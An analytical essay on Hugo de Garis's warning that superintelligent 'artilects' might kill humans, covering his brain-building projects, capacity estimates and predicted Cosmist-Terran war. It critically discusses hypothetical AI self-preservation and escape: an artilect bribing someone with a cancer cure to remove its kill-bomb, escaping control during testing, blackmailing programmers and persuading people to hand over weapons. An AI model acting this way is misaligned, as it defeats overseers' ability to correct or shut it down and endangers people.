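# Hugo de Garis's warning that artilects might kill humans as people swat mosquitoes

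## Who Hugo de Garis is and what he means by an artilect

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired Australian artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who spent about two decades trying to build artificial brains. Since 1989 he has also written about where such work might lead. He uses the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine with abilities vastly above the human level. He warns that artilects might kill people with as little thought as people give to swatting a mosquito, and he predicts that humans will go to war with each other over whether to build them.

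De Garis hoped that his standing as a brain builder would help people take the warning seriously. In *The Artilect War* (2001), an early draft of his book, he wrote that the warning need not depend on his own work, because others would succeed even if he failed. This is partly fair, since one unfinished machine in one laboratory has little bearing on what engineers can build by 2100. But his warning includes dates, and his own projects help show how accurately he predicted them.

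### From physics to artificial brains

De Garis studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics and left Australia in his twenties. He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, then took computing jobs in industry. He grew bored, and at 40 he returned to university in Brussels for a doctorate in AI. There he worked on neural networks, programs made of simple simulated brain cells that pass signals to one another. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each cell influences the next.

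De Garis evolved his weights with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. A run might start with 100 random strings of 2,048 bits, each encoding the 256 weights of a 16-neuron network. The network's output moved a pair of simulated stick legs. The program copied the strings whose legs walked farthest, with small random changes, and deleted the rest. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walked quite well. He went on to a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy, with a separate small network, or "module", for each behaviour. He reasoned that if he could connect enough modules, the result would deserve the name "artificial brain". In this modest sense, the phrase means a large collection of small networks that controls a robot, with no claim to human-like thought.

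Lizzy became very slow once it had a dozen modules. In 1992 an electronic engineer told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays, chips that rewire themselves according to a string of bits. He saw that a genetic algorithm could evolve that string, and so evolve circuits directly in hardware. He named the idea "evolvable hardware", and it became a small research field with its own conferences.

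In 1993 he joined ATR, a telecommunications research laboratory in Kyoto, and announced that he would build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most researchers at the time used tens or hundreds. The project, CAM-Brain, grew its networks inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its neighbours. De Garis wrote some 11,000 rules by hand for the first, two-dimensional version. Under these rules, trails of cells spread through the grid, turned, split and joined, and then carried signals as nerve fibres do. The genetic algorithm evolved the sequence of growth instructions. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), de Garis predicted the breakthrough in less than a year, or a few years at most. He also told a seminar audience, in *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*,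 that he expected to reach the billion-neuron target on time.

Speed was again the obstacle, because an existing machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology needed up to 69 minutes to evolve one module, or about 500 days for a brain of 10,000 modules. So ATR paid Genobyte, a small American firm run by the engineer Michael Korkin, to build a dedicated computer, the CAM-Brain Machine. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) wrote in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* that it would evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in roughly a second. They expected its memory to hold at most 40 million neurons.

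### What the projects delivered

The machine did eventually work, and by 2001 four copies existed, each with room for 75 million neurons. De Garis argued that this was "only one order of magnitude off" his promise, and that the people who had laughed in 1993 would not have laughed had they seen it. That comparison is generous to him, because 75 million was the number of neurons the machine could handle, and nobody had yet assembled them into a brain. His team was still evolving single modules, mostly for simple pattern recognition, and some of those would not evolve at all. He admitted in the same chapter that he still had no artificial brain to show people and that journalists were getting impatient.

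The project's showpiece was a robot kitten, Robokoneko. *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (Bashor, 1999) reported that it should be playing on a laboratory floor within a couple of years, linked by radio to a brain of up to 32,000 modules. De Garis's test of success was whether the kitten could keep an average person amused for half an hour. He never ran the test because the kitten never received its brain.

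De Garis had moved in February 2000 to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (2002), a mailing-list post by the science fiction writer Damien Broderick, contains de Garis's own account of what followed. The machine kept cutting the power in Starlab's old building. Once it ran properly in a new one, Starlab's chief executive withheld part of the price, and the hardware designer switched the machine off over the internet. De Garis had seen it run for about a month. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001. He blamed both men, and his note doesn't give their side. Bad luck with money explains why the project ended, but not why he had hardly begun designing a brain out of modules when the deadline arrived.

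De Garis took a post at Utah State University in September 2001. In KurzweilAI's *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department* (2001), he promised a new brain-building machine, and a new brain with it, every five years. Jeppesen later reported in the university's student newspaper, in *Professor to build mechanical brain*, that de Garis had no machine and was hoping for a grant.

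The grant came in China. *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, described a four-year effort at Xiamen University, from 2008 to 2011, with about 20 people and 10.5 million yuan. The team planned to evolve 10,000 to 50,000 modules to control a two-legged robot, the French-made Nao, so that a casual observer would feel it "has a brain behind it". After six months they had evolved detectors for faces, shoes and mobile phones. The shoe detector rejected faces about 95% of the time. They had also given up on evolving the robot's movements and planned to use the manufacturer's software instead, which left the evolved networks mainly to recognise things. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a member of the team, recounts in *Will China Build AGI First* (2009) that he visited in the summer of 2009 and showed the lab's robot to Chinese university officials.

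De Garis retired in 2010, a year before the project's planned end, and turned to recording graduate-level lectures on mathematics and physics. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, wrote that he "was building" China's first artificial brain there, but nothing indicates that he finished it.

Goertzel took a kinder view in an earlier profile, *Hugo de Garis*, written while the Starlab project was still running. He argued that even if the kitten came to nothing, the work had shown what specialised hardware could do for one part of the problem. That seems right. De Garis did real engineering work on evolved circuits, though he was poor at forecasting how long it would take to get from circuits to a brain.

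### What an artilect is

De Garis defined "artilect" as "artificial intellect, ultraintelligent machine" in the abstract of his first article on the subject, *What If AI Succeeds* (1989). He expected that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons, and that within two, people would know how to use them in brainlike ways. By 2001 he was defining an artilect as a "godlike massively intelligent machine", and by "godlike" he meant trillions of trillions of times above the human level.

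De Garis bases the number on a hardware calculation in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as the book. He starts with the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to about 10⁴ others. Each connection signals at up to about 10 bits per second, so the total is up to about 10¹⁶ bits per second.

He then imagines a handheld object with about a trillion trillion (10²⁴) atoms, each storing one bit. If each atom can flip between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the whole object can make 10³⁹ flips a second. De Garis gives the total as "roughly" 10⁴⁰. He gives 10⁵² for an asteroid-sized artilect, without showing the steps.

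| Machine | Inputs | Bits per second | Multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections × 10 bits per second | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Handheld artilect | 10²⁴ atoms × 10¹⁵ flips per second | 10³⁹, rounded up to 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴, from the rounded figure |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | none given | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

The rounding is harmless. An apple, his usual example of a handheld object, contains more like 10²⁵ atoms, which would give 10⁴⁰ exactly. The asteroid figure is not inflated either. At 10¹⁵ flips per atom, 10⁵² flips a second takes 10³⁷ atoms, which is a rock only about 600 metres across, and de Garis had in mind artilects that measure kilometres. (The number 10⁴⁰ also appears in the 2001 draft, but there it is the number of bits an asteroid could store, and has nothing to do with speed.)

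So the multiplication holds up. The question is whether anyone can build the thing it describes, and whether it would be intelligent.

### How the estimate has held up

De Garis arrived at one bit per atom by extrapolating Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He expected the trend to reach single atoms by about 2020, but it did not. A two-terabyte microSD card, among the densest storage on sale to consumers, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in about a quarter of a gram, or roughly 300 million atoms per bit. Closing the gap would take about 28 more doublings. At one doubling every two years, ordinary products would reach one bit per atom in the 2080s, though it is doubtful that the trend will last that long.

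Storing a bit on a single atom is physically possible. In 2017 a team at IBM did it with a holmium atom and read the bit back, using a room-sized microscope and temperatures close to absolute zero. De Garis was therefore wrong about the date by decades, though the limit he described is not obviously wrong. The error doesn't necessarily undermine his larger scenario, since he places the crisis late in this century.

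The switching speed is further off than it looks, since a fast processor today takes about 200,000 femtoseconds to complete a cycle. Heat is an even worse problem. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a handheld device that erased 10³⁹ bits a second would give off about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than ten times the sunlight that falls on Earth. De Garis knew this and wrote that such circuits would explode. His answer was reversible computing, in which circuits never destroy information and so can in principle avoid this heat. The theory is sound, but ordinary processors still do not work this way, and reaching his figure would require a nearly perfect version of it.

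Even if engineers solved all of this, the result would only be a very fast device. A block of atoms that flips at random 10⁴⁰ times a second computes nothing. A machine's abilities depend on how its parts are organised, which bits per second do not measure.

De Garis's colleagues had accused him of assuming that computing capacity was enough for intelligence, and in 2001 he conceded that he was "open to this objection". In 2008 he noted that the best supercomputers were already close to his figure for the brain and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". The largest now perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, a hundred times that figure. He thought engineers still needed to know how the brain's circuits produce intelligence. He expected molecule-sized robots to explore the brain, neuroscientists to work out a general "intelligence theory", and engineers to build it into artilects.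 He was sure this could happen. A fertilised egg grows into an intelligent, conscious creature, he reasoned, so some arrangement of molecules must be sufficient.

This is a good argument that machines can reach human-level intelligence, but a much weaker one that they can reach trillions of trillions of times that level. The existence of human brains is no evidence that intelligence keeps rising in step with processing speed, and de Garis offers no theory of how the two relate. His simpler argument for a large gap between artilects and humans needs no such theory. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so even an artilect with only human abilities could do the work of a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds.

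AI has also developed differently from how de Garis predicted. The AI systems of 2026 owe their abilities mostly to training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and very little to a detailed understanding of the brain, which he thought essential. His forecasts erred in both directions: he expected atomic hardware too soon, and he told Goertzel around 2001 that "real AI" was still many decades away because nobody knew how the brain worked.

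### Where the warning appears

De Garis repeated the warning for twenty years, often reusing his own sentences. The main texts are:

- **1989:** *What If AI Succeeds? The Rise of the Twenty-First Century Artilect*, an article in *AI Magazine*
- **1990:** *The 21st Century Artilect*, a paper in a philosophy journal, the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*
- **2001:** the second draft of *The Artilect War*, which he put online
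- **2005:** *The Artilect War*, the published book
- **2008:** *The Artilect War*, the conference paper with the capacity estimate
- **2009:** *The Coming Artilect War*, an article in *Forbes*

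## What he wrote about mosquitoes and what the comparison proves

The statement that artilects "may swat humans like mosquitoes" is a paraphrase of de Garis's warning. He wrote similar sentences, but he also compared people to ants, cattle, bacteria and rocks, and these comparisons do not all describe the same danger.

### The wording, from 1989 onwards

The earliest confirmed version of the comparison, which doesn't mention swatting, is in a paper he wrote in May 1989. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) argued that human morality is a product of biological evolution, so nobody could be sure that a highly evolved machine would share it. He added that people have "no qualms about killing" mosquitoes or cattle, and never question their power over such inferior creatures. Once artilects start redesigning themselves, he wrote, people may appear to them "as mice do to us".

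In the first chapter of the 2001 draft, de Garis asks the reader to picture a mosquito landing on their forearm. He calls it "a miracle of nano-technological engineering", with billions of cells that each resemble a city whose citizens are molecules. (Given a mosquito's weight, the number is probably closer to a few million.) People swat it anyway because they see it as a pest. He also mentions the ants that people tread on in the forest and the spiders that they flush down the plughole, and asks who can say that artilects would not feel the same about us. Just before this, he compares an artilect trying to talk to a person with a person trying to talk to a rock.

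The engineering detail matters because it shows that mosquitoes are intricate, yet people swat them anyway. Artilects might likewise kill humans despite the intricacy of the human body and brain.

He came back to the comparison twice in the same draft. In the chapter on the Terrans, his name for people who oppose building artilects, he wrote that artilects might exterminate us for no reason, the way people "swat mosquitoes, just not caring". Later, answering a reader, he wrote that for artilects, killing humans "would be like us killing mosquitoes or walking on ants". These lines are the closest to the paraphrase, and in both he describes what artilects may do, not what he expects them to do.

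In the 2008 conference paper, de Garis left out the insect comparison and wrote only that artilects may begin to see people as "grossly inferior pests". He used bacteria instead when Bruno Bayley interviewed him for *Vice*, saying that he probably kills billions of them with every step across a carpet, "but I don't give a damn". The real number is probably far lower, though his point is about the attitude. The interview is undated, but Bayley introduces him as a professor at Xiamen University, which puts it at around 2008 to 2010. De Garis also imagined artilects deciding that oxygen is bad for their circuits and getting rid of it, which would kill everyone "inadvertently".

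It is unconfirmed whether the printed 2005 book keeps the forearm passage, or whether de Garis mentions mosquitoes in any of four documentaries: *Transcendent Man*, *Singularity or Bust*, the BBC's *Human V2.0*, and Gumbs's *Building Gods* (2006). In a published extract from *Singularity or Bust*, he talks about the war between people who want artilects and people who don't. The 1990 paper and the 2001 draft are therefore the safer sources for quoting him on mosquitoes.

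### The argument, premise by premise

De Garis never set the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Artilects would be at least as far above humans as humans are above mosquitoes.
2. Humans kill creatures that far below them without moral thought.
3. Nobody can be certain that artilects would behave differently.
4. So there is a risk, greater than zero, that artilects would kill humans.

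The first premise holds easily by de Garis's own measure. A mosquito's brain has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has 10¹¹, about 500,000 times as many. He puts even a handheld artilect at 10²⁴ times the human level.

But neuron counts leave out an important difference. People, unlike mosquitoes, can explain what they want, keep agreements, and understand that someone is about to kill them. They would still have these abilities if a faster machine existed. The rock comparison partly answers this objection, since a five-second sentence would seem to last about two months to a mind that runs a million times faster than ours. But an artilect could leave the listening to a tiny part of itself. De Garis makes the same point about cyborgs, people who have added artilect components to their brains. A cyborg could act human with "a trillionth of a trillionth" of its processing time, he writes,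 "but why bother thinking in human terms?" His question is about what the artilect would want, which we can't work out from estimates of its size or speed.

The second premise is often true but not always. People carry spiders outdoors under a glass, keep bees, and pay to protect rare beetles. These creatures are roughly as far below us as mosquitoes are, so the gap alone doesn't decide how people treat them. De Garis partly admits this in the 2001 draft, where he makes an exception for vegans when writing about farm animals. But the premise doesn't have to be true in every case for his purpose, because he only needs to show that a far superior being can kill without a second thought.

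Swatting is a poor model of extinction, though. People have always swatted mosquitoes, and more than 3,000 species of them remain. De Garis says that wiping out humanity would be "as easy as pie" for artilects, but that claim is only about their ability to do it. To get from careless killing to human extinction, he needs either a deliberate campaign or something like the loss of oxygen, which would kill everyone at once.

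He spent most of his effort on the third premise. In his view, a brain with a quadrillion connections is too complex for anyone to design, so engineers will have to evolve it, as he did with his small networks. The engineer needs only the test score. De Garis usually didn't try to understand how his own evolved modules worked, and he thought analysing one would hardly help him design the next. An engineer can therefore observe an evolved brain's behaviour but cannot predict it from the brain's structure. Testing each machine in the factory would not solve this problem either, because a machine of human intelligence might suddenly become far more intelligent during the test and escape control.

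Today's engineers rarely evolve their networks, but they also adjust a huge number of connections to improve a score, and they only partly understand the result. So this premise has held up much better than his forecast of how people would build AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is very weak, because "greater than zero" covers both one in ten and one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. The mosquito comparison gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

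De Garis knew he could not put a number on the risk. He expected that the Cosmists, who want to build artilects, would be unable to give a "realistic" figure either, and that this would frighten the Terrans even more. In one chapter of the 2001 draft he says that humanity cannot exclude a "non-negligible risk" of extermination, but in another he says the chance "may be remote". He also calls it "definitely a plausible scenario" that the artilects ignore us and leave the planet. However, he considers a war between humans almost certain.

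The Terrans would answer that, with the whole species at stake, only zero risk is acceptable, so nobody should build artilects. This argument doesn't need the missing number, but its rule is hard to apply consistently, because refusing to build artilects also carries some risk of extinction if one of them might have stopped an asteroid or a plague.

### Pests, accidents and resources

De Garis treats his examples as if they were interchangeable, but the reason for the killing differs from one to the next.

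| Example | Where he used it | Why the killing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito on the forearm | 2001 draft | The victim is a nuisance |
| Ants on a forest path | 2001 draft | The walker doesn't notice |
| Bacteria in the carpet | *Vice* interview | The walker knows and doesn't care |
| Cattle | 1990 paper, 2001 draft | The victim is useful dead |
| Humans during a shortage of materials | 1990 paper | The victim uses up resources |
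| Humans after artilects remove the oxygen | *Vice* interview | The deaths are a side effect |

People swat a mosquito because it bites. Humans would be pests in this sense only if they troubled the artilects somehow, and de Garis describes one way they could. One of his readers suggested putting a bomb inside every artilect so that people would stay in charge. He replied that an intelligent machine with a survival instinct would find people very threatening and would try to get rid of the bomb, perhaps by offering a cure for cancer to someone who would remove it.

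That is a believable motive for conflict, but an artilect acting on it would be thinking carefully about humans, whereas people swat mosquitoes with little thought. The motive also fits best a machine that is only somewhat ahead of us. If humans were like rocks to an artilect, it would have nothing to fear from them and so would not have this motive to kill them. De Garis treats humans as both beneath notice and a pest, but the less they matter to an artilect, the harder it is to see how they could be a pest.

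The comparison with accidental killing has a different problem. People step on ants because human attention is limited, but an artilect with trillions of times our capacity would presumably know where the humans were. If it trampled them, it would do so because it didn't care about them, as de Garis didn't care about his bacteria.

This leaves killing for resources or as a side effect, which is the most convincing of the three. In the 1990 paper, de Garis imagined that artilects' "moral circuits" might change until they no longer felt sympathy for people. If materials then ran short, they might reduce the "ecological load" by removing the hungriest of the inferior species, humans. For this to happen, a machine only has to be powerful enough to get its way, want something that people depend on, and give little weight to whether they survive. It doesn't have to feel contempt for people or be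 as far above them as they are above mosquitoes.

Later writers on AI risk have argued mostly from this kind of case. In an exchange that Econlib (2016) published, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. He asked the economist Bryan Caplan whether he thought such a machine was not "un-nice enough to be dangerous".

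De Garis's oxygen story is a clear example of a side effect, but the event it describes is unlikely. The atmosphere holds about a million billion tonnes of oxygen, and sealing the circuits in a box would be far easier than removing it all. De Garis also expects advanced artilects to move into space, where there is no oxygen.

### Would artilects respect their makers?

In the 2001 draft, de Garis considers the objection that artilects would recognise humans as their parents and treat them well. He grants that this may happen, but says nobody could be certain of it. This is enough to answer anyone who thinks gratitude would guarantee our safety. His own point about evolution would have strengthened the answer. Attachment to parents evolved in animals that raise their young, so there is no reason to expect it in a machine unless someone puts it there.

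A better version of the objection is that mosquitoes had no influence over what humans came to value, whereas humans may have a great deal of influence over what the first artilects value. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and saying that artilects might be ungrateful doesn't address it.

Another reader pointed out that humans evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them. De Garis called this naive because it relied on trusting the artilects, and he brought up the cows, pigs and ducks that people butcher because they taste good. He could have replied more directly that every species of great ape apart from our own is endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Hardly anyone wanted that to happen, so the apes are a good example of killing as a side effect.

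### Asimov's laws

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots that obey three built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. One of de Garis's readers similarly proposed that engineers could put "respect for humanity" into the basic software of the first artilects, and that later generations would inherit it.

De Garis replied that nobody would know where to put such a law, and he is right. Engineers who evolve a brain without understanding its circuits cannot add one that reliably forbids murder. But evolution favours whatever the test rewards, and engineers could reward gentleness towards people as well as cleverness. They would get a machine that behaves well in tests, which is a weaker safeguard than the laws built into Asimov's robots but still worth having.

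He also argued that random mutations might remove the law, or that clever enough artilects could undo their programming "if they choose to". But a machine that cared about people would have a reason to leave that programming alone, just as a parent would refuse a pill that ended their love for their child.

In his 1990 paper, de Garis argued that every mind must have some top-level structures that nothing higher up can judge. If an artilect experiments on these, it has no standard for judging whether the change was an improvement, except perhaps biology's standard, survival. To go a step further than he did, suppose that many artilects mutate and compete for scarce materials. Those that devote nothing to keeping humans alive could come to outnumber the rest, even if most artilects started out kind.

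This is a serious argument, but it depends on at least some artilects experimenting with their own basic aims. De Garis thought limiting such experiments would lead to "evolutionary stagnation". He didn't show why an artilect couldn't keep improving its memory and reasoning without changing its aims.

Part of his case is also true by definition. He accepted in 1990 that people would build machines that are truly intelligent and yet "totally obedient", but he didn't count them as artilects, because an artilect is "by definition" beyond human control. On that definition no safeguard could work on an artilect, but whether anyone will build one remains an open question.

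### The 2012 essay against friendly AI

In a 2012 essay on the website of *Humanity Plus* magazine, de Garis attacked the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group that hoped to make advanced AI "friendly", meaning it would stay safe for humans however much it later changed itself. According to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), he called the idea "ridiculous, utterly human oriented, naïve and intellectually contemptible", and gave five arguments against it.

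He began by saying that humans are not clever enough to anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times above them. Designers need less foresight than this implies. The programmers of a chess engine cannot predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can predict that it will try to win. Designers of a friendly AI would likewise need to know its aim, but could leave the details to the machine. It is much less clear that they could preserve that aim as the AI repeatedly modified itself.

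Two more of the arguments restate his case about complexity. He argues that future AI will consist of huge neural networks, probably evolved ones, and that people can find out what they do only by running them, by which time it may be too late. This is the best part of the essay, because the Institute needed a way to check a machine's aims in advance.

He also warned that cosmic rays could damage molecule-sized circuits and turn a friendly artilect into an unfriendly one. Computers already detect and correct errors of this kind. Random damage would threaten an artilect's other abilities as much as its friendliness, so it would have good reason to protect itself.

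The remaining argument was that Terran politicians will ban artilects whatever the Institute says, so any money it receives is wasted. 33rd Square considered this the weakest of the five arguments because someone would build artilects anyway. De Garis himself had predicted in 2001 that there would be a global ban and that Cosmists would carry on in secret. If he expects people to break the ban, he has a reason to want someone working on friendliness before they do.

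The two sides agreed on more than the essay's tone suggests. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which defends the approach de Garis was attacking, also treats superhuman machines as a danger and doubts that people could keep one safely confined. De Garis had said much the same in 2001 to a reader who wanted to keep artilects away from weapons. He replied that a clever artilect could bribe or persuade people to hand the weapons over.

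*Why We Need Friendly AI* claims only that "it may be possible" to give an AI human values. To refute that, de Garis would have to show that it is impossible. He cannot do so by appealing to unpredictability, because if nobody can predict how artilects will treat people, nobody can rule out that they will treat them well.

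## The war he predicted between Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis predicts a war between humans over whether to build artilects at all. He told Bayley that he rejects "the Terminator scenario", a war between humans and machines, because people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. Terrans would start the war because they feared extermination, and they could do so even if they were wrong about the danger.

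De Garis is much surer of this war than of extermination, though his wording varies. In the 2001 draft, he calls the war "almost certain" in one chapter and "not certain" in another. In the abstract of the 2008 paper, he writes that it "will" kill billions, but later he calls the war "likely" and writes that the dispute "may" lead to war. "Likely" is probably the fairest summary. He calls the underlying question "species dominance" and expects it to divide this century as the question of who should own capital divided the last.

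### The Cosmists

Cosmists point out that people live about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars. An artilect, they argue, could be immortal, travel between those stars and understand things that no human brain can. De Garis dismisses traditional religion but feels the impulse behind it, and he calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion" because engineers could build its gods. He also thinks people cannot help striving. He expects that once the whole world is rich and at peace, it will suffer a "global ennui" that only a project of this size could cure.

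His best argument is a story about an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago, when bacteria are the only life, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell. Plants, animals and Beethoven's Ninth will never exist. Most people feel this would be a terrible loss, even though many-celled creatures went on to eat countless bacteria. To a Cosmist, refusing to build artilects would be the same act, with humans in place of the bacteria.

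A strength of the story is that it doesn't require anyone to know what artilects would do with their time. But bacteria have no plans or children to grieve for, and they also survived and still vastly outnumber us. So the story is a reason to want something greater than humans to exist, but a much weaker reason to accept human extinction to bring that about.

Committed Cosmists would accept it. In their view, one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion people. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), from the same year, gives a number a trillion times larger. De Garis doesn't derive either number, but they match his ratios of processing speed for a handheld artilect and an asteroid-sized one. Speed is a strange measure of worth, because by that measure the largest supercomputers are already worth more than a person, and nobody would let someone die to save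 one.

The Cosmist case also has an internal problem. De Garis says that never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy", but he also thinks it almost certain that a "zillion" other civilisations have already built them. If so, the universe already has plenty of artilects, and our failure to build more would be only a local tragedy. It would have to be weighed against human extinction, which would also be a local tragedy.

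His other two arguments are about economic and military momentum. Millions of people would have jobs that depend on intelligent machines, and neither the American nor the Chinese military could risk letting the other get ahead. Public pressure might stop commercial research, but governments would protect the weapons laboratories and make them more secretive. De Garis admits that these arguments work "almost by default". They are reasons to think that people will build artilects, but they don't show that anyone should. They have done well as forecasts, since competition with China is now a standard American argument against slowing AI down.

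### The Terrans

The Terrans fear that artilects might kill humans as people swat mosquitoes. Their remedy is never to build artilects, which is the only way to bring the risk to zero. De Garis also gives them the argument that, however small the risk, the Cosmists would be gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. Moving the experiments into deep space would not help, because an artilect could come back.

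The Terrans' strongest point is that a Cosmist can decide for himself that artilects are worth dying for, but he has no obvious right to decide that for several billion others. De Garis adds that if billions of people live in dread of their machines, the fear itself harms them, even if the machines turn out to be harmless.

De Garis then predicts that the Terrans would resort to mass murder. The law excuses someone who kills an attacker to save their family, and the Terrans would extend this principle to killing "a few million" Cosmists to save everybody else. With eight billion people alive, killing eight million would save lives on average only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. A Terran could believe it would, but de Garis expects the attempt to lead to a war that kills billions. If the war killed four billion, it would have to cut the chance of extinction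 by more than 50 percentage points, and he gives the Terrans no grounds for thinking the danger is that great.

They could reply that extinction is far worse than even a very large war because it also prevents every future generation. That is reasonable, and it would justify accepting many deaths, but only if they were confident that the war would prevent artilects for good. De Garis thinks it wouldn't. In the 2001 draft, he expects new Cosmists to appear after every defeat, possibly through several wars, "until eventually the Cosmists win".

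### The Cyborgs

Some Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by gradually becoming artilects themselves. If everyone did this, no humans would be left to be Terrans. De Garis calls the idea naive, because it works only if everyone changes at the same speed. Rich countries would go first, and many people would refuse.

De Garis explains the Terran reaction to Cyborgs with an example. He says a grain of sugar has, in principle, trillions of times the computing capacity of a human brain. (On his own assumptions about atomic hardware, a small grain would have closer to a million trillion times.) A young mother has a grain, rebuilt as a computer, put into her newborn's brain. The baby looks the same, but only about a trillionth of its thinking is now human. In de Garis's view, she has "killed" her baby and is holding an "artilect in human disguise". Terrans would hate Cyborgs as much as they would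 hate artilects, and might fear them more because they couldn't easily tell who was one.

The last point is convincing, because people who suspect hidden enemies often turn on their neighbours. It is less clear that the baby has gone. When a person uses a huge data centre, their brain supplies only a tiny fraction of the total processing power, but they are still the same person because the data centre works for them. Identity therefore depends on whether the added part serves the human part's wishes or has its own. De Garis assumes that the larger part would take over. Even if he is wrong, the war could still break out if enough parents agreed with him.

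### From home robots to war

De Garis described the path to war at length in 2001 and more briefly in 2008. The early steps are much the same in both:

1. Household robots that clean, teach and keep people company improve every year, and their owners start to ask how clever the machines will get.
2. The gap between robot and human intelligence narrows. Priests, journalists and politicians take up the question, and Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties form.
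3. Extremists burn robot factories and assassinate the heads of the companies that make artificial brains.

In the 2001 version, an accident then happens, such as a household artilect poisoning its owner's drinks or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers. Most people, who had tolerated clever machines because they were harmless, now demand a ban. Countries that depend on the industry resist for a while (his example is Japan), but eventually every government sides with the Terrans and begins to spy on suspected Cosmists.

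The two versions end differently. In the 2001 version, a few hundred Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. They build artilects there, along with weapons such as an artificial plague that destroys human brains. When Earth finds out, each side threatens to annihilate the other, and at some point the threats fail. The 2008 version has no asteroid colony. The Terrans seize control of a world government and begin a purge that they expect to kill millions. The Cosmists have expected this and have their own army, so the purge becomes a war.

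He presents the later steps as speculation and says the details don't matter, because many routes lead to the same war. That is a fair reply to objections about details such as the asteroid. But every route requires that artilects be possible, that progress be slow enough for a mass movement to form, that large numbers of people be willing to kill over the question, and that the two sides be roughly equal in strength. If each condition had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. For the total to reach 90%, each would need to be about 97% likely. Even someone who finds every step plausible would therefore find it hard to defend calling the war "almost certain".

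### Would the war be one-sided?

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, expects people to merge with their machines and is optimistic about the result. He has objected that such a war would be short and one-sided, because the people with artilects on their side would be so much more intelligent that the Terrans would have no chance.

De Garis agrees that the Terrans would lose if they waited, but he argues that they would know this too and would strike while they could still win. He calls this period a "first strike" time window, and the spread of Cyborgs would make it feel shorter. The Cosmists would read the same arguments and arm themselves in advance, so he expects a long and terrible war rather than a quick massacre by either side.

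This partly answers Kurzweil's objection. Countries have started wars because they thought a rival would soon be too strong, but they have also passed up the chance. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some people urged its leaders to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. The leaders didn't attack, although they had good reason to expect a dangerous rival. War becomes more likely when the chance to stop a rival is running out, but governments can decide to live with the danger instead.

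The reply also assumes that people would have enough time to organise a war. One of de Garis's readers pointed out that artilects might improve so fast that they would settle the matter before anyone had organised an army. De Garis said that this criticism made him think the most, and he accepted its logic. He called the period between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth the "climbing time". If it lasted only a few years, there would be no artilect war between humans. He thought the public would need five to ten years to react, but he expected the climbing time to last decades, because engineers would first have to work out how the brain functions, piece by piece.

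AI has since advanced with little help from neuroscience, so that reason for expecting a slow climb no longer holds. The climb could still take decades for some other reason, but de Garis would need to say what it is. If the climb is fast, the danger he considered less likely, that artilects do as they please with us, becomes more important than the war between Cosmists and Terrans.

### The debate with Hall

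De Garis defended the prediction in 2009 at a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His opponent was J. Storrs Hall, president of the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes advanced technologies. According to *Debate on AGI* (2009), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Hall argued that rising machine intelligence would create a utopia, while de Garis argued that it would lead to the worst war in history. Ben Goertzel, a former colleague in Xiamen, is also more optimistic than de Garis.

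The two positions are partly compatible. Hall could be right that AI would make life wonderful, and the war could still happen if too few people believed him in time. De Garis also expects decades of useful robots before the trouble starts. To rule out the war, an optimist has to show that the benefits would calm people's fears, which is more a political claim than a technical one. That claim is plausible, since comfortable people have more to lose by fighting. But de Garis can reply that the same prosperity would fund the research that frightens the Terrans.

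### The gigadeath extrapolation

De Garis gets his death toll from a graph of major wars. He gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He then extends the curve to the late 21st century and arrives at billions, which he calls "gigadeath".

He gives no formula, but steady percentage growth reproduces his answer. His figures for deaths in major wars rise by a factor of 50 to 100 from 1815 to 1945. If deaths keep growing at that rate until 2090, a major war would kill between 4 and 17 billion people. The higher figure exceeds the likely world population at that time.

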